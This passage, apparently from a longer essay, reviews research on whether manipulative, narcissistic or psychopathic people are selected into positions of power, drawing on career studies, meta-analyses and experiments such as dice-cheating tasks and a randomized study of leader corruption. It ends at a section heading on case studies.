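Anderson and colleagues studied graduates of selective American universities, but this explains less than one might expect, because the German link also holds among people with degrees. The length of the follow-up could matter more, since a manipulator might win a first promotion within two years but have a bad reputation after 14. In the German data, Machiavellianism also predicted being a chief executive or managing director, which is some evidence against this explanation, but that comparison includes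 only a few dozen records from people in such posts.

### Promotion records from two companies

Company records avoid the problem of people exaggerating their own power. *Longitudinal Effects of Employees’ Big Five Personality Traits on Internal Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Speer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,774 employees of a multinational wholesaler. The company promoted 343 of them after they had taken a personality test. *Personality Traits and Career Success* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,562 professionals at a Japanese business solutions firm that promoted about 4.6 percent of them each year to its highest job class.

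In both companies, agreeableness made no detectable difference to promotion once the researchers had allowed for the other Big Five traits:

| People studied | Outcome | Effect of disagreeableness | Effect of extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alumni, first study | Power at work | None detected | Positive |
| US alumni, second study | Power at work | None detected | Positive |
| German employees | Holding a managerial job | None detected | Positive |
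| Wholesaler's employees | Any promotion | None detected | None detected |
| Japanese professionals | Promotion to the highest job class | None detected | Positive |

Some narrower traits were linked to promotion at the wholesaler, where employees who were less trusting, or less modest about seeking recognition, were somewhat more likely to be promoted. Both links faded when Kordsmeyer and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and region. But the company had those details only for people who still worked there, so the adjusted comparison covered a different group. The researchers also tested 24 narrow traits against several kinds of promotion, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

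Personality mattered less for promotions to senior management than for lower ones. Senior posts may require skills that depend more on experience than on temperament. Or earlier promotions may have already removed the people who differed most, leaving candidates too similar for personality to distinguish them.

The Japanese records show more about why a trait helps people get promoted. Employees who were one standard deviation more extraverted were about 20 percent more likely to be promoted, mainly because they received larger and more complex assignments. Extraverts started with better interpersonal skills, and they also gained more than introverts from each extra year with the same supervisor. Their skill ratings did not rise faster during those years, and supervisors with extraverted staff did not perform better. Wang and colleagues suggest that trust and favouritism explain part of the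 advantage. If so, employees can rise by winning a supervisor's favour, and a manipulator could presumably do the same.

Bluffing seems to have worked less well. Wang and colleagues measured overconfidence as the difference between employees' ratings of their own skills and their supervisors' ratings. Extraverts were more overconfident, but overconfident employees received smaller assignments. A harsh supervisor could have made an employee look overconfident and also given them smaller assignments, so the researchers repeated the analysis using other supervisors' ratings and got the same result. This is the opposite of what Goel and Thakor's model predicts for chief executives, perhaps because a supervisor who sees someone's work every week is harder to impress than a board that sees mainly results.

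The Japanese study cannot show whether personality differences came before the promotions. Employees took the personality test in 2023, but the promotions took place from 2020 to 2024, so the researchers had to assume that personality stayed the same. Kordsmeyer and colleagues cite evidence that people become slightly more extraverted after a promotion, which could account for some of the 20 percent.

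Company tests may also miss manipulative people. Employees who know their employer will see their answers have good reason to seem agreeable, and manipulative employees are the most likely to act on it. This incentive was weaker in the German survey, which promised anonymity, and in Anderson's study, where the students had no job at stake. The two companies' records are therefore better evidence about openly difficult people than about manipulative ones.

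### Wanting power

Unlike these studies, *Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management* (1982) measured the desire for power itself. David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis used data from the American telephone company AT&T, where young managers in the late 1950s had written short stories about a set of pictures. Coders scored the stories for signs of concern with power, achievement and friendly relationships, so the method did not rely on the managers admitting what they wanted. McClelland and Boyatzis then compared the scores with the ranks the men had reached eight and sixteen years later.

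Nontechnical managers rose further if they had at least a moderate need for power, a low need for affiliation (close and friendly relationships), and strong self-restraint. The coders measured restraint by counting how often the word "not" appeared in the stories. A need for achievement helped only at lower levels, where promotion depends more on a person's own work. None of the motives predicted success among managers with engineering responsibilities.

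*Power is the great motivator* (McClelland, 2003) is a reprint of an article that McClelland wrote with David Burnham in the 1970s. It explains why people who want to achieve things may not make good managers. They prefer to do the work themselves and want quick, concrete feedback, but managers have to get results through others. McClelland thought good managers use their need for power to benefit the institution rather than to aggrandize themselves.

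Of these studies, the AT&T study most directly supports the claim that people who want influence get it. Its result also fits the idea that $w$ is higher where a candidate's own output is hard to measure, since the motive made no difference among engineers. But the pattern linked to success has three parts, so we can't credit the need for power alone. The study also covered only men at one company, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. And a restrained manager who wants power for the good of the company is much milder than Christiano's corrupt bureaucrat, even though both fit Christiano's definition of an influence-seeker.

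The wholesaler's records are a rough modern counterpart. One narrow trait in its personality test was "taking charge", or enjoying the responsibility of leading others. After adjusting for age, sex and region, Kordsmeyer and colleagues found that employees who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait had about 17 percent higher odds of promotion. Employees who scored higher on "drive", a craving for achievement, had a similar advantage.

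### Who wins elections in Sweden

Politics is different because everyone who runs for office is seeking some kind of influence, so the remaining question is which of them win. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used records of over 200,000 candidates in Swedish municipal and national elections from 1982 to 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had scores for intelligence and leadership potential from the military's enlistment tests. About nine in ten men in those cohorts took the tests, usually at 18, long before most political careers began.

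Elected municipal councillors scored higher on ability than candidates who lost, mayors scored higher than ordinary councillors, and members of parliament scored highest. Politicians also outscored their siblings, so family privilege cannot fully explain their higher scores. The incomes and occupations of politicians' parents closely matched those of the whole population.

This study includes the losers of each contest, which studies of personality and rank usually lack. But it measures ability rather than the desire for power, so the ablest candidates may also have been the most ambitious or manipulative. It does show that a contest for power can select strongly for competence. In the promotion models, schemers do best when ability is hard to see. Swedish parties, which decide the order of candidates on their lists, apparently see it well enough to promote abler people. A clever schemer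 can still rise under these conditions, but scheming does not easily make up for a lack of ability.

Pay is unlikely to be the main reason people enter Swedish politics. Most council members have ordinary jobs, and their council pay covers only the time they spend in meetings, though a mayor's salary is usually in the top 5 percent of Swedish earnings. Earlier interviews and similar research suggest that people enter politics because they care about policy or enjoy the company of politically engaged people, but a politician who mainly wanted power would probably give the same reasons.

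### Rare people and the highest posts

Studies of careers describe the middle of a hierarchy better than the top. Anderson's participants were about 38 on average, an age at which few people run a large organization. Kordsmeyer and colleagues had only 109 promotions to senior management, and many of those were to posts such as department head. The last few promotions, where the models allow politics the largest role, could work differently without changing these results much. Anderson and colleagues also point out that a trait that does not help people gain power might still help them keep it.

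Extreme individuals are even harder to study in this way. Suppose one person in a hundred is exceptionally ruthless and has three times the usual chance of reaching the top tenth in power. Anderson's two samples, which total 671 people, would include about seven such people. Two of them would probably reach the top tenth, compared with one at most if ruthlessness made no difference. No statistical test could distinguish that result from luck. Yet across a country with millions of employees, the same advantage would put thousands of extra ruthless people in positions of power.

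## Pooled studies of dark traits and leadership

Small studies of personality and rank often contradict each other because chance can obscure a weak correlation. Tomilovskiy and Konovalova (2026), in *The Dark Triad in Managers*, gave a questionnaire to 30 managers and found the highest dark-triad scores at the top level. But if a trait's true correlation with rank were 0.16, about one in five studies of that size would show a negative correlation. A meta-analysis combines many studies so that their chance errors largely cancel out.

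The researchers collect every study they can find, published or not, that measured both the trait and some leadership outcome. They average the correlations, giving larger samples more weight. Many then correct for imprecise measurement, since questionnaires capture a trait only roughly and two people who rate the same leader often disagree. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together. With a reliability of 0.87 for the questionnaire and 0.61 for the ratings, an observed correlation of 0.12 becomes

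$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.61}} \approx 0.16$$

Pooling reduces chance error, but most of these studies measure personality and leadership at about the same time, so even a very precise average can't rule out the possibility that holding a leadership role changes personality.

### Narcissists and first impressions

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples, totaling 3,131 people, and found an average correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and leadership emergence, or 0.16 after correction. For leadership effectiveness, meaning how well a leader gets a group to achieve its goals, it pooled 32 samples, totaling 5,593 people. The corrected correlation was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Published and unpublished studies gave similar results, so journals' preference for striking findings probably did not create the link with emergence.

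"Emergence" in these studies rarely means promotion. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates. In a typical study, researchers put students in a group discussion without an appointed leader and then asked who had led it. Unlike in a survey of managers, nobody starts with power over the others, so a role effect can't explain the result. But the "leader" gains only a high rating. The six samples of working adults gave a slightly lower correlation, 0.12 against 0.17 for students, and emergence there also meant things like ratings of leadership potential.

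Narcissists may also lose some of their appeal as people get to know them. The corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although only five samples covered longer acquaintance and the difference could be due to chance. Grijalva and colleagues also cite a study by Paulhus of student discussion groups that met over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold. A board that interviews an outside candidate for an hour is in a similar position to the students after their first meeting.

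Extraversion accounts for the whole link between narcissism and emergence. Narcissism has a corrected correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, and an earlier meta-analysis put the correlation between extraversion and emergence at 0.33. The link that remains among equally extraverted people is

$$\frac{0.16 - 0.55 \times 0.33}{1 - 0.55^2} \approx -0.03$$

which is effectively zero. This agrees with the career studies, where extraverts usually rose and disagreeable people had no detectable advantage.

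Narcissists still have an advantage if groups reward something that usually comes with narcissism rather than narcissism itself. In both cases the winners are more narcissistic than the losers, so the covariance in the Price equation is positive. The remedy, however, depends on which one groups reward. A firm that stopped mistaking talkativeness for leadership would presumably end up with fewer narcissists in charge, even if it never tested anyone for narcissism. Controlling for extraversion may also remove too much, because extraversion includes assertiveness, and a drive to dominate others is arguably part of narcissism.

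### What a small correlation implies

A correlation of 0.16 sounds negligible, and for guessing who will lead it nearly is. Suppose narcissism had this correlation with rank in a firm of 10,000 people, and the top 10 percent held the leading posts. (This is a generous assumption, since 0.16 comes mostly from student discussions.) Suppose also that narcissism and rank both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, and that the relationship between them is a straight line. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the leaders' average narcissism would be

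$$0.16 \times 1.755 \approx 0.28$$

standard deviations above the mean. About six in ten leaders would be more narcissistic than the average employee, compared with five in ten if there were no link.

The difference is larger among the most narcissistic employees. About 228 of the 10,000 would score more than two standard deviations above the mean. About 41 of them would hold leading posts, compared with 23 if narcissism made no difference, so this group would be 1.8 times as common among leaders as in the whole firm. But the other 187 would have no leading post, and less narcissistic people would hold 959 of the 1,000 posts.

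The same correlation matters more for scarcer posts:

| Correlation with rank | Average trait score of the top 10% | Extreme people in the top 10% | Extreme people in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.2 times as common | 1.4 times as common |
| 0.16 | 0.28 | 1.8 times as common | 2.5 times as common |
| 0.33 | 0.58 | 3.0 times as common | 5.2 times as common |

These figures are cumulative over a whole career. If reaching the top tenth takes three promotions, a correlation of 0.16 implies a $w$ of only about 1.2 per promotion for extreme narcissists.

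The figures for people with extreme scores depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, which is often untrue of dark traits. On many tests, most people score near the bottom and a few score very high. The table's estimates are therefore rough for narcissism and poor for psychopathy.

### Psychopathic tendencies

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples on psychopathic tendencies. These tendencies had a weak positive correlation with leadership emergence, a weak negative correlation with leadership effectiveness, and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers and help them develop. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that nothing suggested "every executive suite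 is staffed by psychopaths".

Among men, psychopathic tendencies had weak positive correlations with both emergence and effectiveness, while among women they had almost no link with emergence and a negative one with effectiveness. Landay and Harms wrote in a summary for SPSP, a society of personality psychologists, that men are sometimes rewarded for behaviour that women are punished for. The effectiveness ratings fit that explanation, but the difference in emergence could have another cause, because men with these traits may seek more leadership posts than women with the same traits.

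The type of leadership emergence matters too. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that Landay and colleagues found a positive link between psychopathic tendencies and the number of leadership positions people had held, but not between those tendencies and peers' ratings of informal leadership. We would expect this if people with psychopathic tendencies apply for more posts, or impress those who make the appointments, without winning over their colleagues.

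Good work is unlikely to explain the slight advantage of people high in psychopathy. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples totaling 49,350 people and linked psychopathy to worse performance at work.

### How common are psychopaths among executives?

The weak pooled link seems to conflict with a popular claim that psychopaths are many times more common among managers than among other people. Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011) reported a rate of nearly 4 percent for managers and 0.2 percent for the general population. Both figures come from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), but they are based on two different tests.

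Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies or American branches of global ones, assessed 203 people whom the companies had picked for management development programmes. Their positions ranged from professionals with no subordinates (45 people) to chief executives and presidents (21 people). He scored each person on the Psychopathy Checklist, a 40-point clinical scale, using interviews, company records, his own observations, and conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Eight people, or 3.9 percent, reached 30, the usual research threshold for psychopathy.

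The community sample had taken a shorter version of the checklist, with a maximum of 24 points, so Babiak and colleagues multiplied the managers' scores by 24/40, which turns the threshold of 30 into 18. They report that 3 percent of the managers reached 18, compared with 0.2 percent of the community sample. (It is unclear why the share fell from 3.9 percent, since everyone at 30 or above should still have counted.) At a lower threshold of 13, for "possible" psychopathy, the shares were 5.9 and 1.2 percent. The managers' average score was slightly lower than the community's, so the difference in these shares comes from a handful of managers with very high scores.

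Luck is unlikely to explain the high scorers, since a random sample of 203 people from the community would probably have included one or none. With so few cases, though, the true share among similar managers could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. Selection and scoring are bigger problems. The companies were not chosen at random, and they knew that Babiak was interested in problem employees. Babiak alone scored the managers, though he consulted Hare and another psychologist about some of them. If he was a little harsher on glib, confident people than the community study's assessors were, that could explain part of the gap.

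The gap is also suspiciously large. Under the bell-curve assumptions used above, psychopathy's correlation with rank would have to be above 0.4 for psychopaths to be fifteen times as common among managers, even if these managers were the top 1 percent of the population. They were clearly a less exclusive group, so the correlation would have to be even higher. Landay and colleagues found nothing close to a correlation that high. This is only a rough check, because psychopathy scores don't follow a bell curve.

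Babiak's data contain a better test of whether psychopathy helps people rise. If it did, vice-presidents should have scored higher than supervisors, but the correlation between psychopathy and rank was 0.02. The companies were also no more likely to regard high scorers as having high potential. The paper lists none of the nine people who scored 25 or more among the chief executives and presidents, though with so few cases that means little. An article from the British Psychological Society nevertheless gives the impression that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin (2010), in *Leaders without ethics in global business*, argue that psychopaths are more common at senior levels, citing a survey of 346 white-collar workers, but such a survey can't rule out a role effect either.

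Babiak's study does support the claim that some people with very high psychopathy scores get and keep good jobs despite doing them badly. Higher scores went with better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30), but with worse performance appraisals (−0.41) and much worse ratings as a team player (−0.71). Babiak and colleagues conclude that such traits don't necessarily hold people back, because charm can hide poor work. But the companies had put two high scorers on probation, one for a conflict with his boss and one for poor technical work, and both took legal action in response.

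### Machiavellians, and who does the rating

Marbut, Harms and Credé pooled research on Machiavellian leaders from 163 samples with 510,925 people (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*). Followers of these leaders described more abuse, more burnout and less job satisfaction. A leader's Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half the variation in the quality of the leader's relationships with followers (a correlation of about −0.7) and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision (a correlation above 0.5).

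These correlations are very large for personality research, but the method may have inflated them. If the same employee rates both a boss's personality and his behaviour, an employee who hates him will probably call him both manipulative and abusive. Still, these figures are much larger than 0.16, and some of the difference is presumably real.

On average, Machiavellians had no reliable advantage or disadvantage in holding leading posts, seeming like potential leaders, or getting good ratings from bosses and coworkers. The German panel study, by contrast, found that they were more likely to become managers. Both results could be right if manipulation helps some people or works in some workplaces and backfires elsewhere. *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness* (2022), which compared 153 leaders using ratings from their subordinates and superiors, found that Machiavellians who were also politically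 skilled succeeded as transformational leaders. Averaging skilled and clumsy manipulators together could easily hide an advantage for the skilled ones, who are most likely to matter at the top.

Marbut told Dolan that acting like a hawk is safe only until the doves "collectively swarm on you". Such retaliation can push $w$ below 1, but Marbut's results suggest that it often doesn't happen. Machiavellians' reputations stayed stable over time, and people tended to regard those with long tenure as ethical. This weakens one possible explanation for why Anderson and colleagues found no advantage for disagreeable people after 14 years, which is that manipulators rise early but their reputations later hold them back.

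The answer to how good a leader is depends a great deal on who gives it. Grijalva and colleagues broke down the link between narcissism and leadership effectiveness by rater:

| Who rated the leader | Samples | People | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 11 | 1,941 | 0.29 |
| Subordinates | 10 | 1,697 | 0.12 |
| The leader's boss | 19 | 3,390 | 0.04 |
| Colleagues | 8 | 1,523 | 0.02 |

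Narcissists rate their own leadership highly, but other people mostly rate them no better or worse than other leaders. Grijalva and colleagues therefore left self-ratings out of their main results. A study that asked managers to rate their own success would link narcissism to success even if narcissism had no effect.

Oddly, subordinates rated narcissists slightly higher than bosses did, though the ranges of error overlap. But a leader can look effective overall while treating some people badly. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) pooled 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership.

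Machiavellians harm their subordinates most, and their bosses and colleagues tend not to know how bad the worst cases are. This matters because bosses usually decide promotions. Marbut recommends interviewing a candidate's subordinates and guaranteeing their anonymity, which would give a board some of the information that a vote by subordinates would. But that information may not be enough, because the companies Babiak studied already had the poor appraisals on file when they chose people for development, and some managers may prefer a ruthless subordinate.

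## Experiments on who seeks power and who is given it

Unlike correlations between personality and rank, experiments can separate self-selection, favouritism and role effects, because the researcher decides what people are told about a post, which candidates a manager sees, or who gets power over whom. Few experiments involve a real promotion, so they are better evidence of what could happen in an organization than of how often it does.

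### Who applies

Dishonest people have good reason to deny being dishonest, so economists often measure dishonesty with a die. Each participant rolls it in private and reports the result, and higher numbers pay more. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who reports a six is lying. But only about one in six people would roll a six, so if far more than that report a six, some of them must be lying.

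When each person rolls the die only once, the task measures only the honesty of the group. To compare individuals, Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, roll a die 42 times each and paid them half a rupee per point. Honest totals average 147, and only about 1% of them reach 173. About a third of the students reported 173 or more.

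The students who cheated more were also more likely to want a government job. Overall, 43 percent wanted one, with roughly 46 percent among students with above-median totals and 40 percent among the rest. The ratio of these two rates, which serves as $w$ at this step, is about 1.15. The difference of about 6 percentage points has a wide margin of error, but a comparison using the whole range of totals gives a firmer result in the same direction.

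Hanna and Wang tested whether cheating at dice for a few rupees predicts corruption in office. They gave the same task to 165 government nurses, whose attendance researchers had recorded on surprise visits over two years. Nurses were present in about half of the checks. Those with above-median dice totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent while drawing pay. A nurse's total did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up, so badly run clinics are probably not the explanation.

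The true link between dishonesty and absence may be stronger than this. The researchers could not pay officials in cash, so the nurses rolled for sweets, and they cheated much less than the students did. Luck alone would give honest totals a standard deviation of 11 points. The nurses' totals had a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so luck accounted for about two-thirds of their variance.

India fills most civil service posts by written exam, and cheats in the study scored about as well as honest students on tests of ability. An exam that picks the ablest applicants would therefore leave the share of cheats about the same. If cheats are overrepresented among applicants, they would be overrepresented in the service too.

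But manipulating people is different from taking money when nobody can prove it. In another game, each student could send a fellow student a false message about which of two options would pay the recipient more. About 30 percent lied in all three rounds, and they were no more likely than the others to want a government job. Lying to someone this way is closer to what a Machiavellian does at work, so the Indian result is better evidence about petty theft than about scheming.

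In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern. They studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. A correct guess paid two kroner, about 33 American cents, and nobody could prove that a student had changed their guess. After 40 rounds, the researchers estimated how often each student cheated:

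$$\text{cheat rate} = \frac{6}{5}\left(\frac{Y}{40} - \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

where $Y$ is the number of correct guesses the student reported. An honest student gets about 6.7 right, which gives a rate of zero. Someone who reports 20 has an estimated rate of 40 percent. Roughly 15 percent of the students barely cheated at all, and about 20 percent cheated practically every time they could.

Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36 percent of the time, versus 46 percent for the others. The most honest students account for most of the difference. Among those who virtually never cheated, 53 percent preferred public service, compared with about 35 percent of those who cheated at least half the time. That makes $w$ about 0.66 for the frequent cheaters, well below 1.

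These were stated preferences, but Barfort and colleagues later looked up the jobs of 155 students who had graduated. The preferences predicted the jobs well. Cheating was linked to actual jobs about as strongly as to stated preferences, although with so few graduates the link to actual jobs could have been due to chance.

Pay explains some of the Danish pattern. Starting pay in the Danish public sector is about 5,000 kroner a month lower than in private firms. The students who cheated more also cared more about pay and gave less to charity, and these two measures account for about 30 percent of the gap in cheating. The researchers also asked students which sector they would choose at other levels of pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who chose it had a cheat rate 12 percentage points higher than those who chose the public job. The gap was 9 points at the actual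 difference in pay. When the public job paid 10,000 kroner more, those who chose it cheated more than those who chose the private job.

Many developing countries pay public employees more than private firms do, so pay alone might explain why India and Denmark differ. Opportunities for bribery could also matter. People who hope to profit from corruption may join a corrupt service and avoid a clean one, so each service would tend to stay as it is. Neither study varied the opportunities for corruption, and two countries are too few to separate their effect from that of pay. Either way, dishonest people seem to go where they expect to do well, which in Copenhagen was mainly finance, rather than seek public office for its own sake.

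Wanting a secure job in a ministry is also very different from wanting power. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality*, which includes three experiments with 981 people in all, comes closer to measuring the desire for power. It reports that people high in dark traits reacted to the distress of feeling unsure about themselves with more hostility towards others, which in turn increased their motivation to lead. If that holds at work, a reorganization or a round of layoffs might attract more ruthless candidates than a quiet year would. But people can say they want to lead without giving up time or risking defeat, as a real candidate has to.

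### Appeals to villagers in Pakistan

In *Good Politicians*, Gulzar and Khan (2025) studied people who could stand for office in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan. J-PAL's *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan* reports a sample of about 9,310 men in 192 villages. According to an early outline, *Politicians* (Gulzar, 2015), field staff met randomly selected citizens one on one and held training sessions open to the whole village. They presented office either as a source of personal benefits, such as respect and influence, or as a way to provide services to the community.

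The appeal to help others made people more likely to run for office and to be elected than the appeal to respect and status did. A year later, Gulzar and Khan found that it had also brought policy closer to what citizens wanted. These effects appeared only under certain conditions, so changing the wording won't always improve the field of candidates.

This result doesn't fit well with a simple version of self-selection in which a fixed group of influence-seekers stands. Who stood depended on what the organizers told people about the job, and fewer people stood when the advertisement promised influence. A firm that advertises a senior post mainly through its salary and status may similarly lose applicants who would have used the post well.

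The improvement in policy is harder to interpret. The public-spirited appeal may have attracted better people, or it may have attracted much the same people, who remembered in office why they had been asked to stand and acted on it. Randomly assigning the message could not separate these explanations. To do that, the researchers would also have had to give some of the winners the other message after the election.

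### Who gets chosen

A candidate also needs someone to choose him, and Mercadante and colleagues (2026) propose that some managers knowingly choose manipulators because they find them useful. Their two main and two supplementary studies included 1,209 people. In one study, managers judged fictional job candidates who had identical qualifications but handled workplace situations differently (UBC News, *Why ruthless characters rise at work and why some managers choose them*). In another, managers rated the dark traits of their own favourite and least favourite subordinates.

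Managers who put their own advancement first rated the manipulative candidates more favourably than other managers did, and described their favourite subordinates as having more dark traits. Managers who try to lead by intimidation were more likely to put themselves first, which in turn was linked to approving of such subordinates. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the possibility that managers like people who resemble them.

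Self-interested managers rated the manipulator more favourably than other managers did, but most managers still preferred the honest candidate. Karl Aquino, one of the researchers, said in Canadian HR Reporter's *The ‘dark’ side of hiring* that the preference reverses only when a manager really prioritizes personal goals. In the statistical model, that happens more than three standard deviations above average self-interest. If these scores follow a bell curve, only about one manager in 740 is that self-interested. A sample of 1,209 would include one or two of them, so the reversal is mostly extrapolated from less self-interested managers.

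Whether a manager chooses someone with dark traits may depend more on the task than on the manager. In a supplementary study, participants read about a leader who wanted to dismiss every employee who refused a COVID-19 vaccine, without looking like the villain. Participants in general, not only the most self-interested, preferred to have the employee with dark traits carry out the dismissals. Organizations regularly need someone to close an office or discipline a popular colleague. Someone who does this work without distress might gain experience and the gratitude of superiors, even if the firm's managers would rather not have hired him.

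These preferences could make the pattern reproduce itself down a hierarchy. A self-interested executive appoints a manipulative deputy, who puts his own advancement first and so appoints others like himself. Whether the pattern lasts depends on how strongly such managers favour manipulators. Suppose they give a share $a$ of the posts below them to manipulators, other managers give a smaller share $b$, and every manipulator who becomes a manager behaves like the first group. If manipulators hold a share $p$ of the posts at one level, the share at the next level down is

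$$p' = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If $a$ is 30 percent and $b$ is 10 percent, a manipulative chief executive has 30 percent manipulators directly below her, 16 percent at the next level and 13 percent at the one after. Under an ordinary chief executive, the figures are 10, 12 and 12 percent, so by the third level it hardly matters which kind of executive is at the top. If $a$ is 90 percent, the figures are 90, 82 and 76 percent under the manipulative executive and 10, 18 and 24 percent under the ordinary one. The difference between $a$ and $b$ is the fraction of the top executive's influence that carries over from each level to the next.

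No experiment has measured $a$ and $b$ for real appointments. The first example is probably closer to the truth for an ordinary firm, because most managers in these studies preferred honest candidates, and even quite self-interested managers only somewhat preferred manipulators. The pattern would be strong only if an executive recruited almost entirely from people like herself or dismissed everyone else.

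Managers' responses to hypothetical candidates and their recollections of favourites are also weak evidence about real promotions. Managers in the experiment knew how each candidate behaved, whereas a real manipulator would try to hide it. Their knowledge makes their partial tolerance of manipulation more striking, but the experiment didn't test skill at concealment, which may be a manipulator's main advantage. When recalling a favourite, a manager may also describe that person as ruthless because the two of them have done ruthless things together.

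A manager's favourite does not always get promoted. A manager who values someone for dirty work has a reason to keep him where he is, and an ambitious subordinate is a potential rival. Aquino warned that the people these managers hire may later "stab them in the back". A manager who expects that might rate a manipulator highly and still recommend somebody safer for promotion.

Followers seem to want different traits in a leader than a self-interested manager does. *The preeminence of communality in the leadership preferences of followers* (Ponce de Leon and Bailey, 2025) reports eight preregistered studies with 3,682 people. Participants especially valued honesty, open-mindedness and compassion in leaders, even at the expense of traits like assertiveness. They also described their ideal leader as warmer and more considerate than the typical leader. We would expect this gap if superiors appoint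 most leaders and subordinates have little say, but it could also arise because power makes leaders less considerate.

In two surveys and an experiment with 334 people in all, however, *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* found that people who felt uncertain about themselves were more likely to support leaders with psychopathic traits. A vote by subordinates may therefore be less effective at protecting an organization from such leaders in a crisis, when more people feel uncertain about themselves.

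### What power does to its holder

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues assigned power at random to isolate the effect of holding a powerful role. They ran two experiments with business students in Switzerland, who played for real money.

In the first experiment, they made 162 of 478 students leaders, who decided how to divide points between themselves and their followers. The default division slightly favoured the leader. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or take another 50 points at a cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. The selfish options therefore always reduced the total number of points. Some leaders had one follower and others had three.

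The estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option rose with both kinds of power:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely as those with the least to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. Positions were assigned at random, so the whole difference comes from the role.

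The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent endorsed the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the results. Every leader then made five decisions with one follower and three options. For the next five decisions, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and for the last five they also received a fourth, selfish option.

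The estimated chance that one of these leaders would act selfishly in all five decisions rose from 20 percent to 25 percent with more followers, and then to 39 percent with the extra option. For leaders whose power did not change, it stayed at about 14 percent. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 81 percent of those who gained power chose it at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53 percent of those whose power did not change. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of gaining power, because the leaders who were about to gain it happened to be more selfish from the start.

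Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but extra power did not have a detectably smaller effect on them than on other leaders. The effect of extra power was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone in saliva but did not alter it, so something associated with it could be responsible for the difference.

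Power may not have changed these people. The new option in the last five decisions offered a leader 150 extra points instead of 50, and someone who resists a small temptation may give in to a large one without any change of character. Having more followers also changed the choice. When a leader with one follower took 50 points, that follower lost 60, but with three followers each lost only 20, which may have felt less cruel. To show that power changes people, experimenters would have to give them power, take it away, and check whether they still behave worse when facing the original choice.

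In real organizations, larger temptations come with senior jobs, so their effect still counts as a role effect, and it could explain much of the bad conduct at the top. Suppose a survey found that senior managers were twice as likely as junior ones to take credit or money at their subordinates' expense. That would not show that the firm had favoured ruthless people at any stage, because a difference of that size appeared within 15 minutes among students who were made leaders at random.

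The effect of holding power can't explain why manipulative employees in the German panel were more likely to become managers later. That panel detected no effect of being a manager on manipulativeness, but power may make ordinary people act more selfishly without changing how they answer questions about lying and flattery. A writer who uses bosses' behaviour to infer what kind of people become bosses is likely to exaggerate how much being manipulative helps people get the job, because that behaviour also reflects what power does to them.

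### Small stakes and no rivals

The Bangalore students could earn at most about three dollars from the dice, and the Danish students about 13. Barfort and colleagues found in pilot studies that the size of the payment made no difference, but they could not realistically have tested sums as large as a chief executive's salary. With such low stakes, the dice task may misclassify the people who matter most here. A patient manipulator has little reason to lie for 33 cents and might score as honest, while an impulsive student who lies for small sums would look much worse but perhaps be less likely to gain power.

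Bendahan's leaders earned more, about $59 on average, but they were around 21 years old and held power for only one session. The Copenhagen students are more relevant to government than most students, because every deputy secretary in the Danish civil service at the time had a degree in one of their three subjects or a closely related field. Still, almost none of the students had spent years in an organization, where their ambition could become more entrenched or a bad reputation could hurt them.

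The followers in Bendahan's experiment didn't know who their leader was and could not refuse the division, complain or leave. The leaders had no rivals to sabotage or allies to reward. The experiment therefore left out most of the checks that could restrain a selfish leader and many of the methods that could help one rise.

The experiment also left out the part of influence-seeking that Christiano's argument most depends on. Selfish leaders ended up with more money, but they could not use it to gain followers, keep their position for another round or choose who led next. An experiment that allowed this might show whether people who take more from others also end up with more power, or whether their followers replace them first.

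## Case studies of parties, unions and firms

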